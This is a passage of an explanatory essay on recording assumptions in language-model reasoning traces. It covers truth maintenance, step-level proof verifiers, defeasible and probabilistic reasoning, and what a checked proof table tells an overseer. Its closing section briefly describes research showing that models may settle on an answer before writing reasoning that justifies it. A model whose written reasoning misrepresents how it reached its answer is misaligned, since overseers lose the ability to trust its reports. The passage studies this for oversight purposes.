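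Assumptions made up 2.8% of the steps, which is five or six per trace on average. Lee and colleagues counted two patterns among them:

| Pattern | How the annotations show it | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Proof by contradiction | A later step contradicts the assumption | 161 |
| Trying one option after another | One assumption leads on to another, such as "n is even" and then "n is odd" | 2,514 |

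Together, these cover 41.9% of the assumptions. Hypothetical reasoning is therefore common in traces, but these counts don't measure whether the models did it properly. The link that identifies a proof by contradiction can also mark an ordinary correction, so some of the 161 may be guesses that the model later fixed. A link from one option to the next doesn't show that the model finished with the first option or covered every option. Lee and colleagues note that few evaluations test this.

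The other 58.1% match neither pattern. Some are probably like an example in the annotation guide, where a model assumes that a certain vibration in methane has a wavenumber of about 3000 cm⁻¹. The model never discharges an assumption like this. The answer depends on it, so an assumption column would list it beside the last line.

The pattern counts are approximate because they depend on the links, which the Gemini models annotated less accurately than the steps. The best F1 score against the human annotations was 0.65 for links and 0.87 for step labels. When a person corrected 30 of the automatic annotations instead of annotating from scratch, the scores were 0.87 for links and 0.91 for step labels.

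### What happens to the wrong steps

Lee and colleagues also had a model judge whether each reasoning step in the mathematics and science traces was correct. In the three reasoning models they tested, an average of 79.6% of the wrong steps had no connection to the final answer. Another 6.0% fed into an answer that was correct anyway, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. The researchers read 30 of the unconnected steps to find out why the model hadn't used them:

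| Reason | Steps |
|---|---|
| The model switched to another approach | 12 |
| The model corrected the step | 10 |
| The model rejected the assumption behind the step | 3 |
| The annotation had missed a link to the answer | 3 |
| The step was irrelevant | 2 |

Of the 30 steps, 22 were abandoned or retracted and only three were rejected assumptions. The sample is small, but most wrong steps in a trace are probably errors that the model abandoned or retracted, rather than falsehoods it stated deliberately under an assumption. Lee and colleagues argue that the deliberate falsehoods need separate treatment.

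Their own judge might confuse the two. To keep its prompt short, they included only the question and the earlier steps within two links of the one being judged. A supposition made ten steps earlier could be left out, and "Cal works on Monday" would then look like a contradiction of the puzzle. Listing the assumption set beside each step would keep the supposition in the prompt without adding much length.

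An editor who deleted everything the model doubted or took back would probably remove a lot of good reasoning from the trace. Steps that the reasoning models followed with an expression of uncertainty were still correct 66% of the time, compared with 78% for steps they approved of and 46% for steps they rejected. When a model explicitly corrected a step, the new version was right 84% of the time and the original 64%, so models also retract correct steps.

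### Branches and a rule for closing them

*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, by Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), comes closer to recording the discharge of assumptions. They gave models 21 kinds of grid puzzle and analyzed reasoning traces from three models that publish them (Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2). The detailed analysis covers one puzzle, Tents, in which the solver places tents next to trees so that no two tents touch and each row and column has a set number of tents.

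GPT-5.2 extracted the claims from each trace and gave each one a status and a scope. The status is stated, derived or tentative, and the scope is either the main line of reasoning or a numbered branch. Only the supposition itself is tentative. Conclusions drawn from it are derived, but stay in its branch. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then identified the earlier claims and the rule behind each derived claim. Applied to the work schedule, with the question about Bob as branch 1, this would give:

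| Claim | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| (g) Ann works on Tuesday | Tentative | Branch 2 |
| (h) Cal works on Monday | Derived | Branch 2 |
| (i) Ann does not work on Tuesday | Derived | Main line |

A claim in a branch can affect the main line only through a rule called tentative discharge. This rule is a reductio step that takes the supposition and a contradiction from the same branch and adds the opposite of the supposition to the main line.

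For Tents, the rule has a second form, which "confirms" a supposition if no contradiction arose. This inference is invalid. Supposing that Ann works on Monday leads to no contradiction, but that doesn't prove she does, since other days might also be possible. It would be a proof if the model had filled in the whole schedule, checked it against every clue and known that the puzzle has only one solution. Berdoz and colleagues wanted to describe what models do, so it makes sense to record the step, but a proof checker would have to reject it. Their rules for Sudoku allow discharge only after a contradiction.

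A branch number also records less information than an assumption set. Suppose a model assumes that Ann works on Tuesday and then, inside that branch, that Bob does too, and reaches a contradiction. This shows that Bob doesn't work on Tuesday if Ann does. As written, the discharge rule puts "Bob does not work on Tuesday" into the main line, where it is false. In a Suppes–Lemmon table, the new line would still have the number of the assumption about Ann on its left.

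A program checks the claims against the puzzle's solution. If the trace presents a branch as a contradiction, the claim that triggers the contradiction doesn't count as an error. Berdoz and colleagues apply this exemption cautiously, because it works only if GPT-5.2 has correctly identified where the branch starts and ends.

They don't report how many branches the models opened, or how many of those ended in discharge. Their closest evidence is a comparison of 35 correct and 10 failed Tents traces on grids of the same sizes. The failed traces averaged 256 claims, compared with 168 for the correct ones, and a smaller share of their claims contributed to the solution (33% compared with 43%). More abandoned branches could explain these differences, but so could other kinds of unproductive reasoning.

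Among the solved puzzles, traces with a larger share of contributing claims also had more accurate claims (correlation 0.58). Berdoz and colleagues conclude that exploration away from the solution is a major source of errors. But some of those errors may be deliberate. Refuted branches can be expected to contain false claims, and these count against the model if the exemption misses the branch.

The extracted citations are too unreliable for computing assumption sets. Berdoz and colleagues checked 200 of the extracted inferences by hand and found 151 fully correct (75.5%). Most of the other 49 lacked a premise. At that rate, if mistakes were independent, only about a quarter of five-step derivations would have none. A premise missing from one line can also be missing from the assumption sets of all later lines derived from that line.

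### Withdrawing an assumption

Programs had to undo guesses long before language models existed. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) traces the usual solution to Jon Doyle's 1978 master's thesis at MIT. Doyle separated the program that draws conclusions from a module, called a truth maintenance system, that tracks which conclusions to believe. His system marked every statement as believed or not believed. When a contradiction appeared, the system gave up one of the assumptions behind it and updated the other statements' marks.

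A conventional truth maintenance system (TMS) allows only one consistent set of beliefs at a time, which makes it hard to compare two possible solutions. de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, removed this restriction by giving each statement justifications, which list the statements it follows from directly, and a label, which lists the assumptions it ultimately depends on. These correspond to the two outer columns of a Suppes–Lemmon table, except that a table line has a single assumption set, while a label can contain several, one for each independent way of supporting the statement.

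The work schedule shows why that is useful. Let G be the guess that Cal works on Wednesday, and treat the three clues as assumptions too, so that a user can withdraw any of them. With the mistaken sentence (c) left out, the labels are:

| Statement | Label | Still supported without G? | Still supported without clue 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal works on Wednesday | {G}, {1, 2, 3} | Yes | Yes, by G |
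| Ann works on Monday | {1, 2, G}, {1, 2, 3} | Yes | Yes, by 1, 2 and G |
| Ann does not work on Tuesday | {1, 2, 3} | Yes | No |

After a withdrawal, the system doesn't have to delete or rederive anything. A statement still holds if at least one of its sets contains only remaining assumptions. If the user restores clue 3, everything that depended on it is immediately available again. The system also keeps the labels as short as possible. The trace could also support "Cal works on Wednesday" with {1, 2, G}, by first placing Ann and Bob, but the system omits that set because {G} is enough.

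A contradiction has an equally limited effect. In one of de Kleer's examples, assumption A leads to b, assumption C leads to d, and A and C together lead to e. When b and d turn out to be incompatible, the system records {A, C} as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that can't hold together, and removes it from every label. This leaves e without support, but b still rests on A and d on C, so the program can go on working with either assumption.

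For the supposition about Ann, the nogood would be {1, 2, 3, "Ann works on Tuesday"}. These are the assumptions behind the contradiction in the table, before the discharge. The basic system can't conclude "Ann does not work on Tuesday" itself, because its justifications can't contain negations. The program using it would have to draw that conclusion and report it as a new statement that follows from the three clues.

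The four acts therefore need different treatment here too. A guess is an assumption that stays in labels until someone withdraws it, which also makes the system suitable for defeasible inference, where new information can overturn a reasonable conclusion. An abandoned supposition can stay in the database, since it appears only in the labels of statements that depend on it. Retracting a bad inference requires changing every label computed from it, because the justification itself was wrong.

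Labels can require a lot of computation, because n assumptions can form up to 2ⁿ sets. De Kleer recommends the system mainly for problems where the goal is to find all the solutions, not just one.

With language models, the harder problem is getting the justifications in the first place. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026), on withdrawing facts from databases that language models have built, points out that truth maintenance solved the problem of propagating retractions only where the justifications are *correct*, and that models don't reliably supply correct ones. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) has a similar limit. It describes a verifier for conversations with language models and proves that withdrawing a record removes exactly that record and its *recorded* dependents. If the model used the guess about Cal without citing it, withdrawing the guess would leave the conclusion in place.

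### A reasoning engine with a similar record

A program that introduces its own temporary assumptions doesn't have to work out afterwards where each one ended. *Generative Logic* (Sergeev, 2026) describes a reasoning engine that contains no language model. The engine starts from mathematical definitions, generates conjectures and tries to prove them, and a separate program checks every step.

Generative Logic tracks suppositions separately from the conjecture's premises. It puts suppositions in nested scopes, much like Fitch's subproofs, and deletes each scope after moving the result out. Each statement also has a list of the premises it depends on, which Sergeev compares to de Kleer's labels.

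In a proof by cases, the list for the result also includes the premises the engine used to rule out a case. These premises are easy to forget. If Ann could work only on Monday or Tuesday, and clue 3 rules out Tuesday, then any conclusion drawn from her working on Monday also depends on clue 3.

Generative Logic also uses the list to detect unnecessary premises. It accepts a conjecture as a theorem only if the proof uses every premise. Given the conjecture that all three clues together imply "Ann does not work on Wednesday", it would find a proof from clues 1 and 2, as on line 8 of the table. It would record the proof but not accept the conjecture as a theorem, because the version without clue 3 is stronger.

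## Which kinds of reasoning do not fit the bookkeeping?

Generative Logic can list every premise a theorem uses because it starts from explicit definitions. People writing for other people leave out most of their premises. They also draw conclusions that new facts can overturn and rely on statements they consider only probable. Each of these causes a different problem for a table of assumptions.

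### Hidden premises and the size of a step

Consider the step "a² is even, so a is even", from the usual proof that √2 is irrational. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, sorts what such a step needs into three groups:

| Group | What belongs in it | In this step |
|---|---|---|
| Local context | Statements from the proof, whether written or implied | a² is even; a is an integer |
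| Outside knowledge | Substantial results from elsewhere | If the square of an integer is even, so is the integer |
| Routine background | Basic logic and algebra | Modus ponens |

The sentence mentions only that a² is even. To conclude that a is even, we also need the unstated premise that a is an integer, because √2 is not even although its square, 2, is. The result that an integer is even if its square is even also has its own proof, which uses further facts about integers. Sun warns that writing everything out down to the axioms would make the reasoning far longer and the model perform worse. Someone has to decide where to stop, and the Suppes–Lemmon format includes no guidance on this.

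Sun's program has a model write out each step's local context and outside knowledge in full. Each step starts as "open" and becomes "verified" once the model has derived its conclusion and found a proof or an exact source for each outside result. The model can mark a step "flawed" only after naming a specific false statement or invalid inference and confirming it on a second look. The program rejects a proof if it confirms a flaw or makes no progress for five rounds in a row. An assumption made for one case of an argument expires when that case ends, as in Fitch's layout. The record therefore covers cited statements and their scope, but not assumption sets.

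The test used 21 AI-written proofs of research problems from a project called First Proof. The table gives averages over three runs. A rejection counted only if the method also located the faulty step.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs rejected (of 10) | Total (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
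| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Codex 5.4, Sun's method | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Sun's method accepted no flawed proofs, but its total score only equaled that of reading one sentence at a time. The other three methods all accepted a proof that relied on a false general rule about covering spaces, which fails for some infinite spaces. Sun's method requires the model to write out such a rule and support it. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when Sun just asked it to find flaws or gaps. Sun suspects that Gemini had seen public discussion of the problems during training. Sun may be right, but the result leaves little evidence that the longer procedure is necessary.

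Unstated conventions caused the three rejections of valid proofs. Two divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix, which specialists assume are positive, although the stated conditions allow them to be zero. The third relied on a property that specialists assume for a certain kind of group. The model accepted this proof after Sun supplied the problem's reference solution.

### Proofs in modules

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) use larger units. A model rewrites a proof as modules (a theorem, propositions and lemmas), each with its own premises, conclusion and prose proof. Each module is essentially a sequent with an argument attached.

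A module can also contain a supposition. For example, a lemma might have three premises, the club's two policies and "it rains", and the conclusion "the club refunds the tickets". Another module can use that conclusion only where it has established or supposed all three premises. PARC, which records only cited steps, has no equivalent.

Pseudo-Formalization records which modules use which others, much as a proof table records cited lines. It separately records which modules inherit premises from the section around them. Each module has available its own premises and those of every module that encloses it, so the list can include premises that the proof never uses, as scope does in Fitch's layout.

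Each check can be short. If no module is longer than L or nested more than D levels deep, the text needed to check one module is at most proportional to L(L + D + 1), however many modules the proof has.

One solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad proved that a set can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The checker detected the difference because the lemma's module put the earlier result next to the argument that used it.

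After checking the modules, the model reviews the complaints and decides which are real errors. Repeating the whole process catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. Barkallah and colleagues compared this with asking the same model to judge the original proof, on three collections:

- **Competition problems.** With GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs, both methods found about 90% of the faulty steps in 200 AI-written solutions. Pseudo-Formalization wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof.
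- **Research papers.** The 100 papers contained 109 errors that their authors later acknowledged. Pseudo-Formalization found more of them, but even after eight runs both methods missed roughly 40%. Both also raised several complaints per paper that matched no known error, though some of those may have been right.
- **First Proof.** Referees had found 24 errors in 16 proofs. In one run with GPT-5.5, Pseudo-Formalization found 66% of them and judging the whole proof found 54%, with almost equal precision. The difference is about three errors.

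The competition solutions averaged 9.9 modules, and each module needed its own check in addition to the translation. Checking that the translation matched the original accounted for about a quarter of the total cost and improved the results only slightly. Without the final review of the complaints, the method did worse than judging the whole proof, so many of the complaints about individual modules must have been unfounded.

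Stating the premises of each piece of the proof helped the model find more errors here. Splitting the proof up without doing this was not enough. When the model judged each original step separately, with the whole solution in view, it needed six runs (about 56 calls) to find as many errors as it found in one reading of the whole proof. Graph of Verification reports a much larger gain from judging one paragraph at a time, so the benefit of splitting seems to depend on the model and the material.

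### Accounting for every change

Theoria, a system that Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, describe, is designed to make missing premises visible. A model rewrites a solution as a series of states, each listing what the solution has established so far and what it still has to find. Each step from one state to the next has a single justification, which is a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. The justification has to cover everything that changed:

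Δ(Sᵢ₋₁, Sᵢ) ⊆ L(eᵢ)

Δ is the set of changes between two consecutive states, and L(eᵢ) is the set of changes that the evidence eᵢ permits. It isn't enough for the new state to be true.

Suppose one state contains "it is raining" and the next adds "the club refunds the tickets", citing the policy of refunding tickets for cancelled matches. The earlier state doesn't include a cancellation, so the solution would first have to add "the club cancels the match" in a separate step, using the cancellation policy.

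Saldivar and Slivinski argue that a hidden premise must either appear in the new state without a justification or be missing from the record altogether. In the first case, the list of changes shows it. In the second, they say a correct verifier would reject the incomplete record, but nothing in the list indicates that a premise is missing. A judge still has to notice the omission, as in ordinary prose.

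They predicted that the format would help with hidden premises and invented citations, but not with arithmetic or misapplied theorems. They tested this on 95 machine-written proofs from 15 fields, with one error planted in each proof. GPT-5.5, which had web search, judged each proof with and without the format.

| Planted error | Caught by Theoria's judges | Caught by a judge of the whole text |
|---|---|---|
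| Hidden premise | 29 of 32 (90.6%) | 20 of 32 (62.5%) |
| Invented citation | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Arithmetic | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Misapplied theorem | 13 of 14 | 13 of 14 |

The results fit the prediction, and the difference on hidden premises is large. But Saldivar and Slivinski give no false-alarm rate for the 15 correct proofs in the test. A stricter judge could catch more errors by rejecting more proofs overall, including correct ones.

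In its main test, on 185 expert-level questions, Theoria turned down 80, although the model's original answer was correct for 58 of them. It approved answers to the other 105, of which 96 (91.4%) matched the answer key. Two models that scored whole solutions did about as well, with 97 and 98 correct among their 105 most confident approvals. The three methods made different mistakes, and approving an answer when at least two of them accepted it gave 102 correct out of 109.

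The format suited some subjects poorly. Theoria approved only 7 of 22 organic chemistry questions in a separate test, and Saldivar and Slivinski acknowledge that its three kinds of justification poorly suit statistical and experimental reasoning.

Theoria also has a way to handle conventions like those that caused problems for Sun's program. If a single standard convention with a published source would resolve an objection, Theoria adds it as an explicit premise and records that it did so. In a Suppes–Lemmon table, the convention would become another numbered assumption, which readers could reject. However, the model might treat a disputed assumption as standard.

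### Conclusions that new facts overturn

Listing every premise doesn't help when a conclusion also depends on the absence of other facts. From "birds typically fly" and "Pip is a bird", someone can conclude that Pip flies. If Pip turns out to be a penguin, that conclusion no longer follows, although both premises are still true. Such reasoning is called defeasible. In the PRoSFI experiments, the model that concluded that Alvaro overcame his challenge reasoned in a similar way.

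An ordinary table handles this incorrectly:

| Assumption set | Line | Statement | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 | Birds typically fly | Premise |
| {2} | 2 | Pip is a bird | Premise |
| {1, 2} | 3 | Pip flies | 1, 2 |
| {4} | 4 | Pip is a penguin | Premise |
| {1, 2, 4} | 5 | Pip is a penguin and Pip flies | 4, 3, and-introduction |

Line 3 is reasonable for someone who knows only lines 1 and 2. And-introduction then pools the assumption sets, which is safe only if a conclusion that follows from some assumptions still follows when more are added. Deductive logic has this property, called monotonicity, but defeasible reasoning doesn't. Nobody has withdrawn an assumption, so de Kleer's labels would still show line 3 as supported.

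Replacing "typically" with "always" makes the problem worse, because the premises that all birds fly, all penguins are birds and no penguin flies together imply that there are no penguins.

Conditional proof causes trouble too. If line 4 were a supposition, Forbes's version of the rule would let the writer discharge it even though the proof never used it, and go from "Pip flies" to "if Pip is a penguin, Pip flies", resting on {1, 2}. Adams (1965) explains more generally in *The Logic of Conditionals* that it is unsafe to use classical logic to infer an "if" statement when learning that the "if" part is true would force someone to withdraw an earlier premise. Here, learning that Pip is a penguin would force them to withdraw "Pip flies".

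To handle exceptions, a table would need another column:

| Assumption set | Unless | Line | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | Pip is a penguin, or Pip has a broken wing | 3 | Pip flies |

When a step combined two lines, the checker would merge both columns and test whether any listed exception followed from the merged assumptions. Line 5 would fail because its assumptions include "Pip is a penguin". *Defeasible Conditionals using Answer Set Programming* (Dennison, Heyninck and Meyer, 2026) uses a programming language whose rules have a similar form: a rule gives its conclusion if the program has derived certain statements and not certain others.

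The extra column makes checking harder because the checker has to consider everything the assumptions imply, not just the cited lines, to confirm that an exception doesn't follow. The writer also has to think of every exception in advance.

The method that Dennison and colleagues implement, called rational closure, works out priorities from the rules themselves, without a list of exceptions. Take the strict rule "penguins are birds" and the two typical rules "birds fly" and "penguins don't fly". The program does the following:

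1. It treats all three as exceptionless. Together they imply that nothing is a penguin.
2. That makes the rule about penguins exceptional, so it gets a higher rank than the rule about birds.
3. For a question about penguins, the program drops the lowest-ranked typical rules until the remaining rules allow penguins to exist. Here, it drops "birds fly".
4. It applies ordinary logic to what is left and concludes that penguins typically don't fly.

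For a question about birds in general, the program drops no rules and concludes that they typically fly. But when it does drop rules, it drops a whole rank at a time. If "birds have wings" were another typical rule, the program would drop it too and could no longer conclude that penguins have wings. A table using this method would have to record the ranks and which rules were in force on each line.

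A simpler option is to make the absence of an exception an explicit assumption. The rule becomes "every bird that isn't exceptional flies", and "Pip isn't exceptional" goes into the table as a numbered assumption. The argument is then deductively valid, and pooling the sets is safe. If the table also includes the claim that penguins are exceptional birds, a solver can detect that the assumptions behind line 5 conflict, but someone still has to decide which one to give up.

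### How uncertainty adds up

An argument can be deductively valid even if its assumptions are only probable. Define the uncertainty of a statement, u, as the probability that it is false. If C follows from A₁ to Aₙ, then

u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + u(A₂) + … + u(Aₙ).

Adams and Levine state this result, which philosophers usually associate with Ernest Adams. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), Patrick Suppes first established it in 1966, nine years after he introduced the proof table.

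In a valid argument, the conclusion can be false only if at least one assumption is false, and the probability of that can't exceed the sum of the assumptions' probabilities of being false. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, illustrates this with two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 of the length of a matchbox. Laid lengthwise in the box, they have to overlap by at least 0.7 of its length. In the same way, if two statements have probabilities of 90% and 80%, the probability that both are true is at least 70%.

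Small doubts therefore add up. The table shows how probable a conclusion must be when every assumption behind it has a probability of 98%.

| Assumptions | Guaranteed probability | If the assumptions are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | at least 90% |
| 20 | 60% | at least 67% |
| 50 | 0% | at least 36% |

If each of 20 assumptions has a 0.98 probability of being true, the probability that all are true is at least 1 − 20 × 0.02 = 0.60. It equals 0.60 if no two assumptions can be false together, and 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67 if they are independent. With enough assumptions, this lower bound falls to zero even if each assumption is almost certain. In Edgington's example of a lottery with a million tickets, each statement "this ticket won't win" is almost certain, but together they imply that no ticket will win.

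A step's assumption set shows which premises' uncertainties to add. In the earlier benefits example, the third step rested on only one of the three premises in VeriCoT's list. If each premise had a probability of 98%, adding the uncertainties of all three would give the step a minimum probability of 94%. Counting only the premise in the step's assumption set would raise that minimum to 98%.

Adding the uncertainties of the cited lines, rather than those of the assumptions, can count the same doubt twice. If two lines both rest on assumption 1 and a later line combines them, the later line's assumption set contains 1 only once. Discharging an assumption removes its uncertainty from the sum. Even if rain is very unlikely, the uncertainty of "if it rains, the club refunds the tickets" comes only from the two policies.

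This applies to the logician's "if", which counts a conditional as true whenever its "if" part is false. If there is a 99% chance that Pip isn't a penguin, then "If Pip is a penguin, Pip flies" is 99% probable, although few people would accept it in conversation.

An assumption set with unnecessary members makes the guarantee weaker than it needs to be. One of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, with everyday statements in place of its letters, has the conclusion "the match is off, and Ann or Bob has told the members". The premises are:

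| Premise | Uncertainty | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The match is off | 1/11 | 1 |
| Ann has told the members | 2/11 | 1/2 |
| Bob has told the members | 2/11 | 1/2 |
| The bar is open | 4/11 | 0 |

Adding all four uncertainties gives a limit of 9/11. Adams and Levine proved a stronger theorem that weights each premise by how essential it is. Ann's and Bob's messages each get a weight of one half because either is enough, and the bar gets a weight of zero, which lowers the limit to 3/11. A proof table that used only Ann's message would reach the same limit, 1/11 + 2/11, but one that brought in the bar through the earlier trick with "and" would not.

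The theorem assumes that every step is valid. If a model judges the steps, each may have some chance of being invalid, and those chances have to be added to the assumptions' chances of being false. If a conclusion rests on 20 assumptions, each 98% likely to be true, and was reached in 30 steps, each with a 1% chance of being invalid, the total is 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70. The conclusion is then guaranteed only to be at least 30% likely. The left-hand column doesn't show which steps to include. A program can find them by tracing the citations back, but neither column shows how likely each step is to be valid.

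### Sampling uncertain steps

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents ARES, a method that estimates both kinds of uncertainty together. ARES starts with a probability for each claim given in the problem, and uses a language model to estimate how likely it is that a set of claims supports the next one. For example, the model might give 0.85 to "Sarah is going for an evening run" when the earlier claims are that she put on running shoes and stretched by the sidewalk as the sun was setting.

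ARES then runs through the chain many times:

1. It includes each given claim at random, according to its probability.
2. The model estimates how strongly the included claims support the first derived claim.
3. ARES adds the derived claim to the included set with that probability, and otherwise leaves it out.
4. It does the same for each later claim.

ARES scores a claim by averaging its estimates over all the runs. Suppose "it rains" has a probability of 90%, the club's policies are certain and the model judges each step perfectly. "The club cancels the match" and "the club refunds the tickets" then both score about 90%, since both fail in the runs that leave out the rain. Each claim is included or left out for a whole run, so ARES doesn't count the same doubt twice. But it treats the given claims as independent, so if a conclusion needed 20 of them, each at 98%, it would score about 67%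 rather than the 60% guaranteed without that assumption.

To estimate all m scores to within ε, with at most a δ chance of a larger error, ARES needs

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. For ten steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, that is 265. Many runs repeat the same question to the model, and reusing the answers cut the number of calls to between 3% and 31% of the theoretical figure.

The guarantee limits only the sampling error, which is the difference between the score and the one the model's judgments would give over unlimited runs. Those judgments can still be wrong, and a model that consistently approved a bad step would give it a precise but wrong score.

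You et al. compared ARES with two simpler methods that used the same model, GPT-4o-mini. The table shows F1 scores, averaged over correct and faulty steps.

| Test | ARES | All earlier claims included | Whole chain judged at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench (mathematics) | 0.640 | 0.596 | 0.643 |
| DeltaBench (long chains of thought) | 0.708 | 0.699 | 0.381 |
| ClaimTrees (artificial rules) | 0.903 | 0.491 | 0.628 |
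| CaptainCookRecipes (cooking steps) | 0.633 | 0.428 | 0.530 |

ARES helped most on the last two tests, which the researchers built to contain inherited errors. In one ClaimTrees chain, a step used a nonexistent rule to derive a symbol, and the next step applied a real rule to that symbol. ARES rejected both steps, the second of which resembles what PARC labels an accumulation error. On the first two tests, ARES roughly tied with the better of the two simpler methods. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, its score on DeltaBench fell to 0.498 because that model often approved steps it should have rejected.

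The tests provide less evidence about uncertain assumptions. When the researchers varied the starting probabilities on ClaimTrees, treating every given claim as certain worked best. Like PRoSFI, ARES does not provide for suppositions. It would usually leave out "suppose it rains", and any later step that needed that supposition would score poorly.

### Analogies, estimates and explanations

Some arguments don't aim to be valid at all. A writer can still put them in a table by stating the uncertain part as a labeled assumption:

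| Kind of reasoning | Argument | Assumption to add |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy | The club gave refunds after last year's storm, so it will after this one | The two storms are alike in every way that affects refunds |
| Estimation | A photograph shows about 400 people, so the club owes about £2,000 at £5 each | Between 350 and 450 people bought tickets |
| Inference to the best explanation | The gates are locked and the pitch is flooded, so the club has cancelled the match | No other explanation of the locked gates is correct |

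For the estimate, the valid conclusion is that the club owes between £1,750 and £2,250.

Kyburg (2013) argues in *Uncertain Inferences and Uncertain Conclusions* that we can in principle move all the uncertainty in an argument into its premises, which makes the argument deductive. But he also argues that people don't reason this way and that it can require a lot of computation. In one of his examples, someone planning a picnic reads a barometer. Strictly, the reading only makes a certain air pressure probable, but people usually accept the pressure as a fact and work out the chance of rain from it.

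Suppose a reading of low pressure has a 98% chance of being right, and the chance of rain is 80% if the pressure is low and 30% if it isn't. The full calculation gives 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 79%, close to the 80% we get by accepting the reading outright. Including the doubt changes the result little here, but with n such readings there can be 2ⁿ combinations of right and wrong readings to consider. Kyburg concludes that accepting a well-supported statement outright is sometimes worth the loss of flexibility.

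Labeling the assumption also means that the checker cannot test the hardest part of the argument. Once a writer has assumed that the two storms are alike in every relevant way, the step to "the club will give refunds" is trivial, and the checker will approve it. Whether the storms are alike depends on evidence such as who owned the club each year and what its rules said. The table lists an assumption as depending only on itself, so it has no place to show how well that evidence supports the assumption.

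## What does a checked table tell an overseer about the model?

If every line of a Suppes–Lemmon table passes the check, the statement on each line, including the conclusion on the last, follows from the assumptions listed for that line. In any situation where those assumptions are all true, the statement is true too.

This guarantee comes from the soundness theorem. *Soundness*, a textbook chapter from the Open Logic Project, states that if Γ ⊢ C then Γ ⊨ C. This means that whenever the rules permit a proof of C from assumptions in Γ, those assumptions entail C. The theorem's proof shows, one rule at a time, that no rule can lead from correct lines to an incorrect one.

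In the refund proof, line 6, "if it rains, the club refunds the tickets", follows from line 5 by conditional proof. Suppose the proof is correct up to line 5, so the club refunds the tickets in every situation where both policies hold and it rains. Line 6 is then true in those situations. If both policies hold and it doesn't rain, line 6 is still true in the logician's sense, because its "if" part is false. Line 6 is therefore true whenever both policies hold.

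The guarantee also depends on the checker being correct. Lean has had a bug that affected its soundness, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician's guide to interpreting such claims. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore used several independent checkers. Two of these come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof.

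Even a perfect checker can't guarantee that the assumptions are true, that the formulas match the question's meaning, or that the model reached its answer by the reasoning in the table. A reviewer can examine the assumptions and their wording by reading a small part of the table, but the table doesn't record how the model reached its answer.

### The assumption set as a reviewer's list

Suppose a model takes 40 lines to conclude that the club can afford to refund every ticket this week, and the last line rests on five assumptions:

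| Line | Assumption | What a reviewer might ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The club sold 412 tickets | Does this include sales at the gate? |
| 2 | No ticket cost more than £6 | Were there any special seats? |
| 3 | The club has £3,000 in its account | On what date? |
| 11 | The bank charges at most 50p per refund | Where did the model get this? |
| 19 | The club has no other bills to pay this week | Has anyone asked the treasurer? |

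The refunds would cost at most 412 × £6.50 = £2,678, so the conclusion follows. The program has already checked the other 35 lines, which contain the calculations and any suppositions that the proof discharges, so the reviewer can concentrate on these five lines and the wording of the conclusion. In an ordinary chain of thought, line 19 might be half a sentence in the middle of a long paragraph.

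The wording of an assumption matters as much as the facts behind it. If the 412 tickets are only the ones sold in advance, and the club sold another 80 at the gate, refunds could cost £3,198. A reviewer who checked line 1 against the advance sales would find the right number and still approve a false conclusion. The number of assumptions can also mislead, because a model can join ten claims with "and" and enter them as one.

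The Riemann proof shows how much reading such a list can save. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the exported proof takes up about 62 gigabytes. Its five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The statement of the hypothesis is two lines long: if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. One checker checked the whole proof in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads.

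The statement was easy to read in this case because experts had already vetted the definition of the zeta function, but this step is often harder. Axiom Math's computer-checked classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena reported in November 2026 that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. Even two lines can contain a mistake that is easy to miss. One natural way to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n when n is at least 3. This is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

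If the formal statement were too strong to be true, nobody could prove it, and the mistake would come to light. A statement that is too weak can still be proved, so the mistake can go unnoticed. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. The code for the paper on Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, correctly proves only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that it had passed could easily have assumed so.

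### A valid proof can come after the answer

A model can settle on an answer first and construct a proof of it afterwards. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a test for this. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, that could predict the final answer from the model's internal activations before it had written any reasoning. Shifting the activations in the direction a probe had identified could make the model change its answer.

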